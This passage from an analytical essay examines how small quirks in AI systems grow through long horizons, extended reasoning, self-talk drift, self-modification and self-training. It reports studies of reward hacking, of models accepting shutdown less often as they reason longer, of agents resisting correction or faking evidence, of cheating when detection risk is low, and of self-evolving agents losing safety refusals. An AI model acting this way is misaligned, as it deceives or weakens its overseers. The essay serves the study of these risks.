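| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Finish now |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.5 | Finish now |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | Either |
| 200 | 0.005 | 2 | Check forever |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 | Check forever |

The behavior changes abruptly between a horizon of 99 steps, where the assistant makes no useless checks, and one of 101, where it does nothing else. The preference is still just as weak, since even at a horizon of 1,000 steps, a penalty of just over 0.009 per check would make the assistant finish immediately. The checking therefore isn't a compulsion by the working definition, although it completely displaces the task.

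A deadline makes the trap less damaging because the user still gets correct code, though late. At a horizon of 1,000, the best plan for an assistant that knows it has 100 steps left is to check 99 times and hand in the code on the last step. That plan is worth about 1.85 to the assistant, compared with 1 for finishing at once.

The trap also depends on whether the assistant's work ends with the task. If a new task arrives as soon as the assistant hands in the old one, delaying one task also delays the rewards from all later ones. When each task takes 80 steps, steady work earns 1/80 = 0.0125 per step, more than the 0.01 from checking, so the assistant keeps working however long its horizon. When each task takes 120 steps, steady work earns only 0.0083 per step, and a sufficiently patient assistant gets stuck checking.

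### Bonuses that wear off

Habituation, in which each repetition is worth less than the last, also removes the trap. If each useless check is worth half as much as the one before, the bonuses are 0.01, 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, and their total never reaches 0.02. In general, if the first bonus is ε and each later one is a fraction λ of the one before, the total stays below ε/(1 − λ).

At a horizon of 1,000 steps, the assistant now makes four useless checks and then finishes, because a fifth check is worth less than the 0.001 the assistant loses by waiting. At a horizon of 10,000 steps, it makes only three more checks.

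Habituation works only while the bonus stays low. If the bonus dropped to nothing after each check but returned in full 20 steps later, the assistant could wait and collect 0.01 every 20 steps. It would then get stuck once its horizon passed about 2,000 steps. Habituation also helps less if it applies separately to each kind of check, since an inventive assistant can keep finding new kinds.

### An experiment with simulated agents

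In *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Prasad (2026) tested bonuses with and without habituation. The agents learned to reach a goal in small grid worlds, some with lava or moving obstacles, by turning left, turning right or moving forward. Prasad then added one fault at a time to imitate seven disorders. For addiction, the fault was a bonus for being on a "drug" tile in the corner opposite the goal, and it never wore off. For OCD, it was a bonus for returning to a checkpoint.

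The original checkpoint bonus also stayed the same on every return, and the agents behaved as the threshold calculation would suggest. They ignored a small bonus and solved the task normally. Above a certain size, they looped endlessly to collect it and their success at the task fell to zero. No intermediate behavior appeared. When Prasad then halved the bonus after each return within an episode, the amount of checking varied gradually instead.

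The table shows the final results for four sizes of each bonus. Prasad trained ten agents at each size, from different random starting points, and measured their behaviour over 40 test episodes. The checking figures come from a world with a gap in a wall of lava.

| Checking bonus | Checking rate | Drug bonus | Share of time on the drug tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.01 | 2% |
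| 0.2 | 16% | 0.02 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 29% | 0.1 | 76% |

Prasad describes both responses as graded, but the drug figures look more like a threshold between 0.02 and 0.05. The average of 50% at a bonus of 0.05 has a wide margin of error (27 percentage points either way), so the drug may have captured only some of the agents. With Prasad's discount factor of 0.99 and a goal worth 1, the formula gives a lower threshold of 0.01. But the formula describes an agent that already knows its options. A learning agent first has to discover the tile in the far corner, and it has little reason to go there once it has learned to head for the goal.

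It is also unclear which agents these figures include. Prasad's rule was to analyse symptoms only in agents that solved the task at least half the time. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude the agents that gave up the goal for the drug.

In a separate three-dimensional world, agents that learned from raw images spent 63% of the time on the tile when given a drug bonus of 0.1. Agents given random signals or a general bonus for novelty did not develop the disorders. An early attempt to produce checking by penalizing uncertainty reduced checking instead, because the penalty encouraged the agents to be decisive.

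### What happened when the bonus was gone

Prasad also trained the most severely affected agents further without the fault, five for each disorder. Checking and drug-seeking both fell to zero. In matched agents that kept the bonus, the checking rate was still 23%, and the drug agents still spent 68% of their time on the tile.

Avoidance was harder to undo. Some agents had learned to avoid a risky route to a better goal because Prasad penalized them whenever danger was in view. After the penalty ended, they chose that route only 20% of the time on average. The margin of error is consistent with one agent out of five recovering fully and the other four not at all. An agent that never takes the risky route can't learn that it has become worthwhile. When Prasad temporarily penalized the safe route, the agents had to try the risky one, and they then chose it 93% of the time even after this penalty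 had faded.

If the same applies to language models, developers could expect further training to remove a habit of needless checking once they stopped rewarding it. But if a mistaken penalty had taught a model never to use a certain tool, that habit might persist because the model would never try the tool again.

Checking in OCD may be closer to the avoidance case, because patients usually check to escape anxiety, whereas Prasad's agents collected a bonus. We therefore can't infer much about patients from how easily the agents stopped. Prasad calls the simulations "computational analogies, not clinical equivalences".

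Prasad added the bonuses by hand, so the experiment also can't show how often training creates one by accident. Prasad didn't vary the horizon and the checking bonus together. The formula implies that doubling the horizon has the same effect as doubling the bonus, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Why quick lures lose their pull

A longer horizon has the opposite effect on a temptation that gives a reward immediately but forfeits a later one. For example, a lure might give 0.3 now but forfeit a reward of 1 that is ten steps away. The later reward is worth only 0.2 at γ = 0.85, so the agent takes the lure, but it is worth 0.35 at γ = 0.9, so the agent resists. The agent starts resisting once the horizon passes about nine steps.

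Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, analysed an early example in the video game Snake. The player steers a snake that grows when it eats a seed and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" that gave k times as many points as a seed but lengthened the snake by several units, which made the rest of the game harder. In simplified notation, with a seed worth r, the snake takes the drug if:

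(k − 1)r > γ × (future value after the seed − future value after the drug)

A higher γ makes the right-hand side larger, both directly and because the future values give more weight to later points. It therefore takes a stronger lure to make the snake go wrong.

The experiment gave weak support for addiction. Behzadan and colleagues kept γ at 0.9 throughout, so they didn't test the effect of the horizon. In one condition the drug was worth 1.5 seeds and added four units of length, and in another it was worth 6 seeds and added eight. Both sets of agents scored worse than agents for which the drug did nothing, but they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, a difference that wasn't significant.

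The paper also gives a condition that would guarantee addiction, namely that (k − 1)/γ exceeds the number of free cells on the board. It describes the stronger drug as meeting this condition, but with k = 6, (k − 1)/γ is 5.6, and the board had 60 free cells. To meet the condition, the drug would have had to be worth more than 55 seeds. A weaker drug could still lure the snake, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

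Prasad tested the effect of the horizon more directly by offering a reward of 0.5 about three steps away or 1 about nine steps away. The larger reward is the better choice when γ is above 0.89. At γ = 0.8, agents always took the nearer reward. At γ = 0.99, they took it 46% of the time, although a perfect planner never would. Agents with a long horizon still had to learn to choose the larger reward.

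Prasad then lengthened the horizon for five agents that had learned at the shortest one, restoring γ to 0.99 and training them further. They still never chose the larger reward because, as with avoidance, they had already stopped trying that option.

A short horizon can protect an agent. Prasad's "manic" agents lost points for staying away from danger, and 70% to 82% of them died in lava. When Prasad also shortened their horizon, the death rate fell to zero, because reaching the lava took several deliberate steps. A longer horizon therefore weakens a quirk that brings an immediate reward and a later penalty, but strengthens one that brings a small reward at every step or a reward only after a long pursuit.

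### Does longer reasoning strengthen a quirk?

Users can often let a deployed language model reason longer, though they can't adjust its discount factor. Longer reasoning leaves the weights unchanged, so any change in a quirk must come from what the model writes and how it uses that text.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, looked for such a change inside three small models from the Llama, Falcon and Qwen families. They trained versions of each model on data in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the examples taught reward hacking. A monitor used a model's internal activity to estimate, at each word, how closely the model resembled the version trained only on reward hacking. The researchers compared direct answers with answers given after roughly 64 to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning.

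In Llama and Falcon models with 5% or 10% bad data, reasoning raised the reward-hacking signal. In Qwen the effect was weaker or reversed. Models without bad data showed no increase, and those with 50% or 90% had little room for an increase because their signal was already high. The pattern suggests that reasoning can amplify an existing fault but doesn't create one.

However, the monitor's signal doesn't prove that a model cheated. For direct answers, the signal matched another model's judgement of whether the answer cheated fairly well, but this can't establish that more reasoning led to more cheating. The monitor also read the reasoning in one case and the answer in the other, which alone could produce some of the differences between models. Wilhelm and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational.

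*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that longer reasoning can make answers worse. It tested models on deliberately misleading tasks. In one, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but the question was surrounded by irrelevant probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always correct without reasoning, but correct only about 85% to 90% of the time with long reasoning. The models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the distraction.

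In another task, models had to predict students' grades from their habits, including study hours, sleep and stress. In the real data, study hours had by far the strongest link with grades (a correlation of 0.73). Without reasoning, Opus 4 gave slightly too much weight to the other factors. Longer reasoning amplified this mistaken belief, and the model's predictions increasingly followed sleep and stress. Including examples of real students and their grades corrected the belief, and the model then kept its focus on study hours however long it reasoned.

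The closest parallel to needless checking came from logic puzzles. When models chose how long to reason, their longest attempts were less accurate and contained excessive second-guessing and testing of possibilities. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, so harder questions can't explain the whole difference in accuracy. But the second-guessing may not have caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake will run into contradictions, which give it good reason to go back and check.

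Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. As the models reasoned longer, Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 60% to 47%, OpenAI o3's rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's hardly changed. Sonnet 4 often expressed uncertainty about whether its stated reluctance was real or simulated. Most of the other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends. These models are more than a year old, and longer reasoning did not hurt performance on standard arithmetic tests, so the results show that amplification can happen but not that it is common.

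### Losing the balance over a long task

Longer tasks also give a quirk more chances to affect what a model does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence of long-running models gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

Simple repeated tasks can show whether the behaviour itself changes over time. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) ran two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times on each of four tasks, with 100 steps per run. One task was to keep two quantities near their targets, as a body does with temperature and blood sugar. In another, the model divided ten units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns. The model received its reward after every step, so it had feedback when it was doing badly.

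Both models could usually keep one quantity near its target. With two quantities or goals, they often did well at first, then pursued one without limit and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by splitting ten units fairly evenly between two goals, then chose 6–4, 7–3, 8–2 and 9–1. From the eleventh step, it gave all ten units to the same goal for the remaining 90 steps. In another run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to a quantity already far above its target, then 20, then 25, and by the end more than 300 at a time.

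This looks more like a compulsion than most of the behaviour in system cards. It crowded out the other goal and continued while the reported reward got worse. It's less clear that any preference in either model had grown stronger. The choices form simple number patterns, which language models are good at continuing. One explanation suggested in the paper is "self-imitation drift", in which a model copies its recent actions instead of following its instructions. If that is correct, clearing the record of past actions should restore the balance between the goals, whereas a preference for one goal should persist.

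A reminder to balance the two goals helped considerably but didn't prevent every failure. Memory limits are an unlikely cause of the failures, because the models had plenty of unused space in their context windows. The paper presents examples of failure rather than overall scores, so it gives little idea of how common each pattern was. The models it tested were also far less capable than current ones.

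*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, connects these results with two other experiments. Models running a simulated vending-machine business sometimes fell into "meltdown" loops and rarely recovered, again with no clear link to their memory filling up. Models playing simulated slot machines chased their losses, and they went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes. Pihlakas and colleagues suspect that a tendency to continue past patterns contributes to the gambling as well.

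### Are long failures systematic or random?

A compulsion should push behaviour in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models' errors do this by giving them the same problems many times and splitting the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ. "Incoherence" is the share of the squared error that comes from variance. If the right number of checks is three, an assistant that always makes five has a bias of 2, a squared error of 4 and an incoherence of 0. An assistant that makes one check half the time and five the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but an incoherence of 1, because its average is right.

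The study tested models from the summer of 2025 on science questions, coding and safety evaluations. On all of these tasks, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models' errors were more coherent on easy tasks, but not reliably so on hard ones. Incoherence rose sharply when a model spontaneously reasoned longer than it usually did on a problem, while a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence slightly.

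These findings are evidence against the idea that long reasoning generally turns a small quirk into a fixed aim. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

They don't rule out compulsions, though. Incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the systematic error also grows. If bias² doubles from 1 to 2 and variance rises from 1 to 6, incoherence goes from 50% to 75%. The measure also compares separate attempts, not the steps within one. If a model with two goals fixates on one in half its runs and on the other in the rest, its average is balanced and its errors look entirely random, even though it is stuck within each run. The failures in the balancing tasks, which started at unpredictable times and then persisted, could look like this.

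The measure also requires a correct answer to compare with, so it is hard to apply to hidden or open-ended goals. Hägele and colleagues still take quirks that come from training seriously. They argue that if models are unlikely to end up coherently pursuing goals nobody trained them to have, researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking and badly specified training goals, which produce the bias.

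### Conversations that drift

A model can also amplify its own habits by talking to a copy of itself. When Anthropic let two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely, they tended to move from discussing consciousness to thanking each other, then to spiritual themes, emoji and near silence. The interview *Claude Finds God*, with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, compares the result to Buddhism or Eastern mysticism. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic saying that the pattern "emerged without intentional training for such behaviors".

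A simple calculation shows how a slight leaning could have such a large effect. If each reply adds 1 unit of a favourite tone and carries over a fraction c of the tone already there, the tone settles at 1/(1 − c). A user who keeps returning to business might hold c to 0.5, so the tone settles at 2. A copy of the model that echoes almost everything might raise c to 0.95, so the tone climbs towards 20, even though each reply still adds only 1 unit.

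Other models drift too, but toward different patterns. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. According to the conference version of the paper, debates between copies of the same model settled into stable patterns that depended on the model rather than the topic. A forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, gives examples from 30-turn conversations, including one in which two copies of the same model ended up repeatedly exchanging the lines "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale".

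Anthropic repeated the experiment with later models. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an outside digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most common topic in 200 conversations per model:

| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |
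| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether it is performing | About 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty | 50% |

The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Section 7* of the same digest, which also reports that 55% of that model's conversations ended in coherent loops about the conversation itself, instead of bliss or strings of emoji. Mythos Preview's spiritual behaviour also declined in a separate audit, though it is uncertain what this means (*Section 5*). Conversations have therefore continued to settle into some end state, but that state has changed from model to model.

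Drift in these free conversations is weak evidence of compulsion, because the models have no task to neglect and lose nothing by continuing. Anthropic also saw spiritual drift within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which the models did have a role or a task, which is harder to dismiss. However, Nautilus describes a set of conversations that the models ended naturally before they reached the spiritual stage. A stricter test would give two copies a useful job and a clear way to stop, then measure how much of the job they left undone to continue the conversation.

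### Letting a drive be satisfied

If endless bonuses are dangerous and bonuses that wear off are not, developers could try to design an AI system's values so that the bonuses for pursuing them wear off. Pihlakas and colleagues favour goals with a target range, like those of a living body, because overshooting the range is as bad as falling short, so the system has no reason to take extreme measures.

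*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) proposes a related method for behaviour that is useful in moderation. It draws on a psychological theory that each pleasant experience has a weaker but longer-lasting unpleasant after-effect, and that these after-effects add up if the experience is repeated too soon. Henry and colleagues would give an AI system similar values, so that it could work out how often an action is worth repeating. Unlike Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, the office worker in their example needs only five paperclips, gains less from each additional one, and is worse off with each one after the fifth.

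In the proposed method, the system chooses limits by looking up similar actions in a database and asking people about unfamiliar ones. If the limit for code checks is too low, the system might skip a check that mattered. The value of repeating an action also depends on timing. Eating a slice of pizza every two hours is worth more than eating the same number of slices at once, because hunger returns, but a recurring appetite can also keep an agent busy indefinitely.

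Limits don't remove every reason to continue, either. Suppose an assistant's total checking bonus is capped at 0.02. If it is only 99% sure that it has received the full amount, and another check would settle the question, that check is worth 0.0002. At a horizon of more than 5,000 steps, this outweighs the delay, so the assistant checks again to make sure. The balancing tasks also showed that a model can overshoot a target even when its instructions and rewards both make the limit clear.

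Another proposal is to directly satisfy an unintended drive that an AI system already has, if that takes few resources. For a model that wants high grades, developers could guarantee most of the grade as long as they don't catch it undermining them. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds half the time, cheating always succeeds unless someone notices, and a model caught cheating gets a grade of 0. If success gets a 1 and failure a 0, cheating gives a higher average grade whenever the risk of getting caught is below 50%. If the model instead gets 0.95 for any honest attempt and another 0.05 for success, honest attempts average 0.975, and cheating gives a higher average only if the risk is below 2.5%.

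Satisfying a model's easily satisfied preferences could also make it more useful on work that is hard to check, since it would have less reason to make its work look better than it is. But a model with little left to gain might stop trying after its first failure. If it also has more ambitious aims, those could then determine its behavior. The model also has to believe the developers' promise, and the developers have to know what its preferences are. Asking may not help, because a model may deny having such preferences whether or not it has them.

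Further training could undo the arrangement by teaching the model to care only about the part of the reward it doesn't yet have. That would resemble the moving set points in some models of addiction.

The checking assistant shows why the form of the extra reward matters. Giving it 0.01 for every step, whether or not it checks, removes the reason to check but not the reason to delay, because the rewards stop when it finishes. A single reward on completion works better. At a horizon of 1,000 steps, however, that reward would have to exceed 9, since endless checking is worth 10 and the task itself only 1. Finishing would then be worth more than ten times as much as before, which would give the assistant a much stronger motive to hand in code that only looks finished.

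## Self-modification and training on one's own output

When an AI system influences its own development, its values can change in two ways. It can edit itself deliberately, after comparing how it would behave with and without the edit. Or its outputs can become training data for it or its successor, without anyone deciding that its values should change. The creature words that reached GPT-5.5's training data are an example of the second.

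### An agent that can rewrite its values

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analysed idealized agents that can rewrite themselves at every step. Each agent has a utility function, which gives every situation a score from 0 to 1, and tries to maximize the discounted sum of these scores. The agents differ in how they evaluate a future in which they have changed:

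- **Hedonistic agents** score the future with the values they will have by then.
- **Ignorant agents** use their present values, but predict their later actions as if the edit had no effect on them.
- **Realistic agents** use their present values and correctly predict what their edited selves would do.

In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a score of 1. A hedonistic agent makes the change because no other future could score higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, its total score is 100, whatever happens on the board. A realistic agent keeps its original utility function because it currently values winning at chess, and its modified self would have no reason to win.

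Everitt and colleagues prove that this holds for every realistic agent that chooses optimally. If an edit would make the agent act worse, by its present values, in some situation that could come up next, the edit lowers the expected score, so the agent keeps its old policy. Any edit it accepts leaves it acting as well as before by its original values, and the same reasoning applies to the next edit. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

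A realistic version of the checking assistant would keep its quirk at its current size. With a bonus of ε = 0.01, it makes four checks, and the fourth is worth 0.0025 to it after accounting for the time the check takes. If it deleted the bonus, its later self would stop at three checks, which by its present values would lose 0.0025 per task. If it raised the bonus to 0.03, its later self would check until it ran out of steps, and most of those checks would each lose almost 0.01 by its present values.

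A hedonistic version that could change only ε, the bonus for checking, would raise it as far as possible, since its later self would then score every check more highly. If it could rewrite all its values, it would do better to give every situation the top score, which would leave it no reason to check anything. So a hedonistic agent would enlarge a quirk only if that were the easiest way to raise its score.

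The ignorant agent is the one prone to modifying itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that it assigns equal value to editing itself and leaving itself alone. An assistant like this might delete the line about when to stop checking while tidying its instructions.

A realistic agent protects bad values as firmly as good ones, so the theorem offers only limited reassurance. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent would resist developers who tried to correct a mistake in its utility function. The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with its evidence, for instance by making the chess program report false wins. Finally, it assumes that the agent knows what each edit will do. A real system editing its own weights would know this only roughly, so unintended changes could build up even if it tried to avoid them.

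### The unwilling addict

A realistic agent uses the same values to act and to judge edits to itself, whereas people are often more divided. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who craves a drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts against his own will. Frankfurt contrasted him with a willing addict, who would try to restore the craving if it faded.

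The realistic assistant is like the willing addict. An assistant like the unwilling addict would act on its bonus for checks but judge edits to itself by values that exclude the bonus. By those values, the fourth check loses 0.0075, so deleting the bonus would gain 0.0075 per task. If the edit took effort worth 0.5, the total gain would exceed that effort after 67 tasks.

The assistant might still leave such a small quirk alone. If the edit had a 1% chance of ruining all its later work, the average loss would be about 0.009 per task, more than it would gain by removing the quirk. A quirk that caused 20 needless checks per task would lose the assistant nearly 0.4 per task, so it should accept up to about a 40% risk of ruining its later work to remove that quirk. On this reasoning, reflection is more likely to remove a large disowned quirk than a slight one.

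To remove a quirk from itself, an AI has to know that it has the quirk, and a model's description of its own behaviour can be wrong. The values that conflict with the quirk have to control the decision to edit, even though they don't control the checking. The AI also needs an edit that changes the right part of itself. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rejected the answer 48 while answer thrashing, but doing so in words didn't alter the memorised link in its weights. Finally, the quirk must not interfere with the repair, as it would if the assistant kept re-checking its own edit.

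An AI that met only the first two conditions could ask its developers to make the change. If the checking is just a stored habit and the agent's values include no bonus for it, even a realistic agent with a single set of values has a reason to remove it.

### Learners taught by learners

Unplanned feedback can occur without any such judgement. Linguists have studied a human version of it, called iterated learning, in which each person learns a behaviour from someone who learned it the same way. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) models this process mathematically. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it assigns to each possible language before hearing any examples. The learner updates these probabilities using the previous learner's examples, chooses one language, and produces examples for the next learner.

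What happens to a slight bias depends on how learners choose a language. They can sample, choosing each language in proportion to how likely they think it is to be correct, or they can always choose the most likely one.

Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages that also applies to the checking assistant. Each new assistant adopts one of two styles, re-checking finished code or handing it in right away, and starts with a 60% prior in favor of re-checking. It then sees one piece of its predecessor's work. Half the time, the job is one where both styles look the same. The rest of the time, the work shows the predecessor's true style with 95% probability.

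When the example is uninformative, an assistant that samples its style adopts re-checking 60% of the time, while one that picks the most likely style always adopts it. The table shows the chance that an assistant re-checks if the first assistant in the chain learned from a predecessor that handed in its work without re-checking.

| Generation | Assistants sample | Assistants pick the likeliest style |
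|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 53% |
| 2 | 50% | 76% |
| 3 | 56% | 87% |
| 5 | 59% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |

When learners sample a style, the chain reaches 60%, which is exactly the original lean. The habit becomes more common because the chain started without it, but it never exceeds each learner's own lean. When learners pick the most likely style, the chain reaches 95%. A lean of 51% would also end at 95%, because only the direction of the lean matters here.

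Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) concluded in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* that passing a language from learner to learner can turn weak biases into strong universal features. An earlier short paper with the same title, by Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, gives results for a toy language with four meanings, each of which can take one of four forms. The learners' prior slightly favored regular languages and gave completely regular ones a combined probability of about 2%. When learners picked the most probable language after hearing ten examples, 58% of languages were completely regular in the long run. With three examples, 84% were.

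*Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a similar effect in people. Participants redrew an abstract picture in a chain, each copying the previous person's drawing. The pictures grew steadily simpler when participants drew from memory, but kept their complexity when the picture they were copying stayed in view.

More data slows the growth of a bias. If each assistant in the checking example saw ten pieces of work instead of one and picked the likeliest style, only about 10% of chains would be re-checking after ten generations, though the share would eventually rise to about 85%. Fresh data lowers the long-run share more. If the ten examples came half the time from an outside source without the habit, the share would be about 2%. But with one example per generation, the same mixture would only lower it from 95% to 68%, because a learner with so little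 evidence falls back on its bias.

Language models don't fit neatly into either column. Griffiths and Kalish note that standard neural network training can amount to picking the likeliest hypothesis. But a model trained on text in which 60% of programmers re-check can learn to reproduce that rate, which is closer to sampling. Training it next on only its highest-scoring outputs would push it back towards the second column.

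*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) treats training on a model's own text as iterated learning and finds that passing on 50,000 passages per generation slows the amplification of biases but does not eliminate it. The mathematics of iterated learning is only a guide to how language models behave, though. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and that a chain of them may gradually forget the true data instead of settling at a stable bias.

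### Models that mark their own work

A shorter loop occurs within a single task, when a model criticizes and revises its own answer. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how this affects the way a model rates its own work. In the translation test, a model translated a sentence, listed its errors and tried again, keeping the revision only if it scored it higher than the previous version. Scores ranged from −25 to 0, with 0 meaning a perfect translation.

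A graduate student scored 50 translations from Yoruba before revision and after ten rounds of it. GPT-4 overrated its first attempts by 8.1 points on average and its final versions by 14.6. For Gemini, the gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6. The translations hadn't measurably improved. In one case, GPT-4 gave its second revision a perfect score, while the human rater gave it −11.

The models' weights stayed the same throughout, so no preference had grown. Each round kept the revisions that the model rated highly, including those it overrated, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. The gap also widened when models picked the best of several attempts, rising from 8.8 points with one attempt to 20.9 with 32 for the smallest Llama 2 model. Training the model on the selected attempts could build the error into its weights, but Xu and colleagues measured only the effect of selection.

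When a separate evaluator told the models where their errors were and how serious they were, the models' tendency to overrate their own translations shrank, and the translations kept improving over five rounds. The evaluator could see a correct translation, which isn't available in many real tasks. The largest Llama 2 model also did better than the smaller ones, because its bias stopped growing after the fifth round.

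These models are old, and not all newer ones favour their own outputs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight did, nine marked their own outputs down, and three showed almost no bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own outputs down the most. A model that grades its own training data could therefore weaken its habits as easily as strengthen them.

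### Preferences hidden in numbers

Filtering the data may not be enough to break the loop. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported what they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another's preference from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the design and repeat it:

1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with an animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
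2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining 10,000 lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

When the animal was the wolf, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and in up to 50.4% afterwards. A word filter like the one OpenAI used for goblins would have removed nothing from the training data.

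The effect was fragile. The 50.4% figure comes from tests that used the same introductory prompt as training. Without that prompt, it fell to 12.9%. Nief and colleagues had used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small set of added ones. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' models, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation covers those results.

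Passing on a preference also doesn't necessarily strengthen it. The teacher's instructions were extreme (the cat version included "You think about cats all the time"), and the experiments covered only one step from teacher to student. If each student picked up half of its teacher's preference, only about 3% of the original would remain after five steps. The experiments do show that a quirk can pass from teacher to student even when the training data is filtered for explicit mentions of it.

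### Agents that learn from their own records

Some agents now update themselves between tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested agents that retrain their own model, store lessons in memory, build tools or reorganize their workflow. Safety declined with all four methods.

The largest fall in refusals came from memory alone. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, and 54.4% with its notes in view. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

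Refusing harmful requests had never helped the agent with its programming problems, so the agent had no reason to mention it in its notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes the general mechanism, in which a step that selects updates without checking a constraint can keep updates that are unsafe in other settings, even when usefulness and safety don't conflict. This looks more like the loss of an unrewarded motive than the growth of a quirk.

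A simulated customer-service agent is a closer match. Shao and colleagues followed it for 100 rounds and gave it ten test queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when the share of unsafe answers jumped. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it concluded from this one case that refunds earn high ratings.

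The rule was stored in the agent's memory, so deleting the entry should have removed it. In a related test with hand-written memories, leading models often repeated actions that had earned good ratings at the user's expense, but none did so without the memories. Telling the models to treat memories as references and decide for themselves cut the average rate of unsafe actions from 71.8% to 51.4%. The same advice raised the coding agent's refusals only to 66.9%.

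Changes to the weights were harder to reverse. Models that set themselves coding problems and trained on the solutions gradually became less safe over 200 steps, and no single incident explained the decline. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

Shao and colleagues also tested a computer-using agent before and after it trained itself, and it too became less safe. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that the agent's rate of unsafe completions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. According to the survey, it is an open question whether a loop without any human input can stay safe.

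*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that a society of agents that keeps evolving in isolation can't stay safe, because information about its safety constraints inevitably decays. The checking chain loses information in a similar way. After ten generations, it hardly matters whether the first assistant re-checked its code. But losing the original instructions doesn't determine which way behaviour will drift. The chain ends up with the behaviour its learners tend towards, so a closed group that tended towards caution could become more cautious.

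Outside checks on each update reduce harmful changes, but they also block useful ones. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards halved the share of harmful updates that agents adopted, from 12.4% to 6.2%. The share of improvements they missed rose from zero to 16.5%, because the safeguards made the agents more reluctant to change but no better at judging which changes were good.

### How AI development compares

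When developers use one model to help build the next, the process mostly resembles the unplanned case. Models write training examples, grade answers and produce code, so their habits can reach a successor without the models intending it. But new models also learn from human writing and from tasks with checkable answers, and people test them and choose what to change, as OpenAI did once it noticed the goblins. A habit is most likely to reach the next model when one model both writes and grades the training examples and people wouldn't think to look for the habit.

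Current training resembles deliberate self-modification less closely, because people still choose the data and rewards. The resemblance is closer when a model designs the scoring for its successor. An assistant that valued needless checks would, like the realistic agent, have a reason to reward them in the next model. An assistant with no such aim might also reward them because it considers an extra check part of careful work.

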